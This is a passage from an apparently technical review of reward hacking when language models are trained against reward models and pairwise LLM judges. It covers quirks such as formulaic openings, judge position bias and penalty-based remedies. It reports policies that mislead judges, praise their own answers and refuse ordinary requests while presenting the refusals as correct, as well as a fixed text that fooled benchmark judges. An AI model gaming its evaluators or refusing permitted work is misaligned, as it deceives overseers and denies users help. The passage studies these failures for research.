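At least two developers describe using pairwise judging to train complete models. According to Moonshot AI's technical report on Kimi K2 (2025), the model acts as its own critic on open-ended prompts, comparing its responses in pairs against written criteria. Some of those criteria are meant to prevent reward hacking, and the developers keep updating the critic with results from tasks that a program can check. The Beam team compares each response with an anchor response, which requires one comparison per response instead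 of one per pair. In both cases pairwise judging was one part of a much larger training process, so we can't infer from the finished model's quality how much the comparisons contributed.

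## Direct evidence that reward models and comparing judges get exploited

A benchmark average can drop without showing what went wrong, so some researchers also count particular habits in a policy's responses.

### Two policies and the habits they learned

Baldo and colleagues trained both their counseling policy and their story-writing policy from Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, a language model that had already been post-trained. The counseling reward model learned from clinical psychologists' preferences, and the story reward model from people's preferences between stories. Training ran for 200 steps, each with 32 prompts and 16 responses per prompt. The researchers didn't divide the advantages by the group's standard deviation.

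The outside measure for counseling was MindEval, in which one language model plays a patient for ten turns and another grades the counselor from 1 to 6 on five qualities. For stories, it was EQ-Bench Creative Writing, which grades from 0 to 100.

| Training reward | Counseling, best | Counseling, final | Stories, best | Stories, final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model alone | 3.69 | 3.37 | 58.9 | 54.8 |
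| Reward model with penalties | 3.92 | 3.80 | 62.1 | 60.5 |

When the policy was trained with the reward model alone, the reward model's score kept rising while both benchmarks peaked and then fell. Two other judges' grades for the same counseling conversations also declined. About half of that decline was in one of the five graded qualities, natural and unrepetitive language. The policy's language became more formulaic, and that grade fell from 3.29 at the best checkpoint to 2.52 late in training, while clinical accuracy fell only from 3.66 to 3.54.

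Training also made particular habits much more common. Almost none of the counseling replies opened with "Okay" at the start, but about 60% did by the end. Almost all of the final stories contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt. Habits also spread to the reasoning that the policy wrote before each story, although the reward model scored only the story. The share of reasoning that named r/WritingPrompts, the forum the prompts came from, rose from 1% to 59%. Training reinforces the reasoning along with the story that follows it, so a habit in the reasoning can spread without earning any reward itself.

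Opening a reply with "Okay" is a problem only when the policy does it repeatedly, and a reward model can't detect the repetition if it scores each reply without seeing the others. Baldo and colleagues therefore tried training on conversations in which the policy wrote up to four replies to a simulated patient and the reward model saw the earlier ones. The MindEval score still rose and then fell.

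### Quirks that some or all of the group share

Suppose four replies to one patient would score 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0 on quality alone, relative to the reference response. The reward model adds 0.4 to any reply that opens with "Okay". Only the two weakest replies open that way in the first group below, while all four do in the second. Each advantage is the reply's reward minus the group's mean reward, as in Baldo and colleagues' training.

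| Group | Quality | Opens with "Okay" | Score | Raw advantage | Sigmoid advantage | Win-rate advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 | No | 1.3 | −0.05 | −0.008 | −0.17 |
| 1 | 1.2 | No | 1.2 | −0.15 | −0.025 | −0.50 |
| 1 | 1.1 | Yes | 1.5 | 0.15 | 0.024 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.4 | 0.05 | 0.009 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 1.3 | Yes | 1.7 | 0.15 | 0.021 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1.2 | Yes | 1.6 | 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.17 |
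| 2 | 1.1 | Yes | 1.5 | −0.05 | −0.007 | −0.17 |
| 2 | 1.0 | Yes | 1.4 | −0.15 | −0.022 | −0.50 |

In the first group, all three rewards make the "Okay" replies more likely and the better replies less likely. The sigmoid's effect is the smallest, but only because nothing rescales it. Dividing by the group's standard deviation puts the "Okay" replies 1.79 standard deviations ahead of the others under all three rewards.

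Every reply in the second group has the quirk, and advantages within a group sum to zero, so the replies with the quirk have an average advantage of zero. Training now favors the better replies again, but it does not discourage "Okay". A quirk can therefore spread until every response has it and then remain without penalty, whichever transform the developer uses.

*Beam Model Technical Report* expresses this as an equation. If a share p of responses show a behavior, and their rewards lead the others by g standard deviations within a group, the logarithm of the behavior's odds grows at a rate of about

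2c · g · p(1 − p),

where c is a constant of the training setup. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 when half the responses show the behavior, but about 0.01 when 1% or 99% do. The Beam team fitted c on one completed run and measured p and g on a few dozen groups before reinforcement learning began. From these they predicted whether a misbehavior would grow or shrink under different reward functions. A companion equation for the reward itself predicted gains across 318 runs with a correlation of 0.79.

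Growth is also slow when a behavior is so rare that most groups don't contain it. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained policies with GRPO against language-model judges, including one with a deliberate loophole. In one run, the policy began exploiting the loophole around step 150, after about 300 responses had got past the judge. Another policy, not primed with the behavior, produced it only 5 times in 76,800 samples and never adopted it.

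### Penalties written during training

Baldo and colleagues' remedy, Dynalize, adds a second source of information to the reward. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses along with their scores and looks for flaws in those with positive advantages. If it finds the same flaw in at least two groups, it writes a penalty describing that flaw. A smaller model then checks every new response against the active penalties, and training subtracts 0.5 from the reward for each one that applies. A penalty is removed when none of the sampled responses triggers it.

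In the first group above, a penalty for opening with "Okay" would lower the last two scores to 1.0 and 0.9. The four advantages would then be 0.2, 0.1, −0.1 and −0.2, which matches the order of quality. No sigmoid or ranking of the original scores could produce this order, because those scores put the "Okay" replies on top and contain no information about why. The penalty works because another model has read the replies and judged the opening to be a flaw.

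The proposing model wrote 20 penalties for counseling and 15 for stories. The counseling penalties covered habits such as asking several questions at once and explaining the science behind an exercise when the patient hadn't asked. The story penalties covered faults such as needless epilogues and skeptics who change their minds after one short speech. "Okay" spread as before until a penalty covered it, probably the one on conversational filler added at step 47.

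Penalties raised both the best and the final benchmark scores, so they did more than prevent the late decline. Late in training, the reward model's average score was lower with penalties than without them (0.92 vs. 1.00 for counseling and 10.9 vs. 12.2 for stories). A developer who chose the policy with the higher reward-model score would therefore have picked the worse one in both cases.

The method has to detect a quirk before every response has it. Subtracting 0.5 from all four rewards in the second group would change nothing. If 60% of responses have a quirk independently of one another, a group of 16 almost always contains some without it. At 99%, every response has the quirk in about 85% of groups, and a penalty has no effect in those groups.

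By the end of training without penalties, more than 90% of counseling replies had at least one of the 20 listed flaws, and the average reply had more than four. With penalties, the average was below two. This comparison is somewhat biased toward the penalized policy, because the list came from its own training run and the same judge counted the flaws. The benchmark scores and the simple count of "Okay" don't have this bias.

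Baldo and colleagues also tried to fix the reward model. They added about 15,000 new training pairs to the original 30,000. In each new pair, a high-scoring response with none of the listed flaws was labeled as better than one with at least one of them. The new reward model's accuracy on held-out pairs rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%. A policy trained on it still improved and then declined, this time with mostly different habits. Correcting the known errors evidently left others that the policy could exploit, and ordinary accuracy tests showed little sign of them.

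Adding a reward term can create a new loophole. *Multi-Reward Hacking* trained policies with GRPO and gave them a bonus for short answers on top of the reward for correct ones. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model solved only 22% of problems within four attempts, compared with 58% when only correct answers could earn the bonus. Many of Baldo and colleagues' penalties target wordiness, so a policy could avoid them by writing very little. Their penalized counseling policy doesn't seem to have done this, since it finished ahead on all five MindEval qualities.

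### Biases that a policy can and can't use

Pairwise judges often change their verdicts when the two responses swap places. In *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025), Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite did so for 25% of pairs, a small Qwen3 model for 44% and Llama3-8B for 76%. *Benchmarking LLM-as-a-Judge for Long-Form Output Evaluation* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini chose the same position both times for 79% of the pairs in one dataset. In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026), reordering the responses changed one reward model's benchmark score by 46 points.

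The size of position bias depends on the judge and the setup. *BayesJudge* (2026) found 142 order-dependent verdicts from DeepSeek-V4-Flash on a set of summaries and 908 from Claude-Haiku-4.5, which mostly favored the second response. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) had judges rank five responses at once, and a response's chance of ranking first varied only between 18% and 22% by position. The longer response won 53.7% of the comparisons implied by those rankings.

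A policy controls its responses' length, tone and flattery, so the effect of even a judge's mild preference for these can accumulate over training. It can't exploit position bias directly, because the training code decides the order in which the judge sees the responses.

Tripathi, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025), in *Pairwise or Pointwise?*, tested whether comparison makes these biases worse. They had another model rewrite the response a judge had liked less in a more confident, wordy or flattering style. The rewrite reversed the judge's preference in about 35% of pairwise comparisons, but in only 9% when the judge scored each response alone. Some rewrites may have improved the responses, but the judge saw the same rewrites in both formats, so this can't easily explain the difference.

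Some of that stability comes from single scores often being tied. When Tripathi and colleagues gave judges two responses that followed the instructions equally well, single scores tied 85–93% of the time and pairwise verdicts only 2–7%. Ties are correct in that case, but coarse scores can also tie when the responses really differ. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) found that single scores tied on 67% of pairs, and that pairwise judging recovered useful distinctions among them.

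Neither format is clearly more resistant to deliberate attacks. *Is LLM-as-a-Judge Robust?* (2024) found comparing judges harder to mislead with a fixed phrase than judges that gave absolute scores. But Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, misled both kinds of judge by submitting one fixed text as the answer to every prompt. The text got a length-adjusted win rate of 86.5% on AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares answers in pairs, and a score of 9.55 out of 10 on MT-Bench, which scores answers singly.

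### Policies trained against judges

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a policy comes across a judge's weaknesses during training, without an attacker deliberately searching for them. They used gpt-oss-120b as a gold judge and trained smaller Qwen3 judges on its verdicts, some to score each response from 0 to 9 and others to compare pairs. They then trained policies with GRPO in groups of eight, using either the single scores or the within-group win rates as rewards.

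When the judges gave verdicts without reasoning first, the policies exploited both those that scored single responses and those that compared responses. The training judge's ratings kept rising, while the gold judge's ratings eventually fell. With single-scoring judges, using a larger judge delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a KL penalty didn't prevent it either.

With both formats, policies trained against judges that reasoned first learned to write text that misled the judge about the task and praised their own answers. The researchers discovered this by reading the responses. The gold judge's ratings had also risen, which made the problem seem solved. One of the policies trained on single scores used this tactic in all 100 responses they checked, refusing ordinary requests and presenting the refusals as correct.

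The same tricks worked on GPT-4.1, the judge for the Arena-Hard benchmark. On the benchmark's creative-writing prompts, an 8-billion-parameter Llama policy trained on single scores scored 89.6%, and one trained on win rates scored 90.8%, close to the best models listed. A developer watching for the outside measure to fall as the proxy reward rose would have missed this exploitation, because both rose.

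This is the closest test of the two formats in training, and it didn't show comparison to be safer, but the pairwise runs covered only one starting policy because they took about six times as long. The judge's strength may matter more than the format. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that, within a model family, policies tend to exploit weaker judges faster.

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) got a better result from pairwise comparisons than from a reward model's scores. It trained one 32-billion-parameter policy on the scores with GRPO, and another on the verdicts of a judge that compared each response with a randomly chosen response from the same group.

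| Training reward | Average length | Length spent justifying the response | WritingBench | In-house quality score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model, single scores | 1,872 | 417 | 8.87 | 2.83 |
| Pairwise judge | 1,292 | 58 | 8.29 | 3.84 |

The policy trained on single scores wrote much more text explaining how well it had met the request, and many of its responses became unreadable. It still scored higher on WritingBench, a benchmark that also provides some of the evidence for ranking judges.

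The pairwise judge was less accurate than the reward model on the team's own writing comparisons, 57.5% against 64.7% on one set, so higher accuracy can't explain the better policy. But the pairwise run also used a different algorithm, which gave each response an advantage of 1 or −1. In a second pair of runs, which started from a model that had already had supervised training, human raters preferred the pairwise policy's response 28 times and the other policy's 18 times, a difference that could easily be chance, and had no preference 120 times.

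### Missing counts for sigmoids and ranks

Baldo and colleagues trained only on centered raw scores, with and without penalties, so we can't tell from their counts whether sigmoid or rank-based rewards would have slowed the spread of "Okay" or "galactic".

The closest counts of particular habits under a bounded reward come from Wang, Nagpal and colleagues, who used the log-sigmoid with PPO. Fu and colleagues ran experiments with GRPO, but they tracked win rates and didn't count particular habits. For ranks made from a reward model's own scores, the direct evidence is a few sample texts in *GOPO* and sample pictures in *Pref-GRPO*. Liu, Yu and colleagues tested within-group win rates directly, but with a pairwise judge as the scorer.

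Repeating Baldo and colleagues' training with a sigmoid and with ranks would fill much of this gap. Their setup leaves out the division that weakens a ceiling, and counting "Okay" or "galactic" takes only a text search. The Beam team's method could give a first estimate with less compute. A developer could score a few dozen groups from the starting policy, apply each transform to the same scores, and compare how far responses with a given habit lead the others. This would work for habits the starting policy sometimes shows, but not for one that first appears during training.
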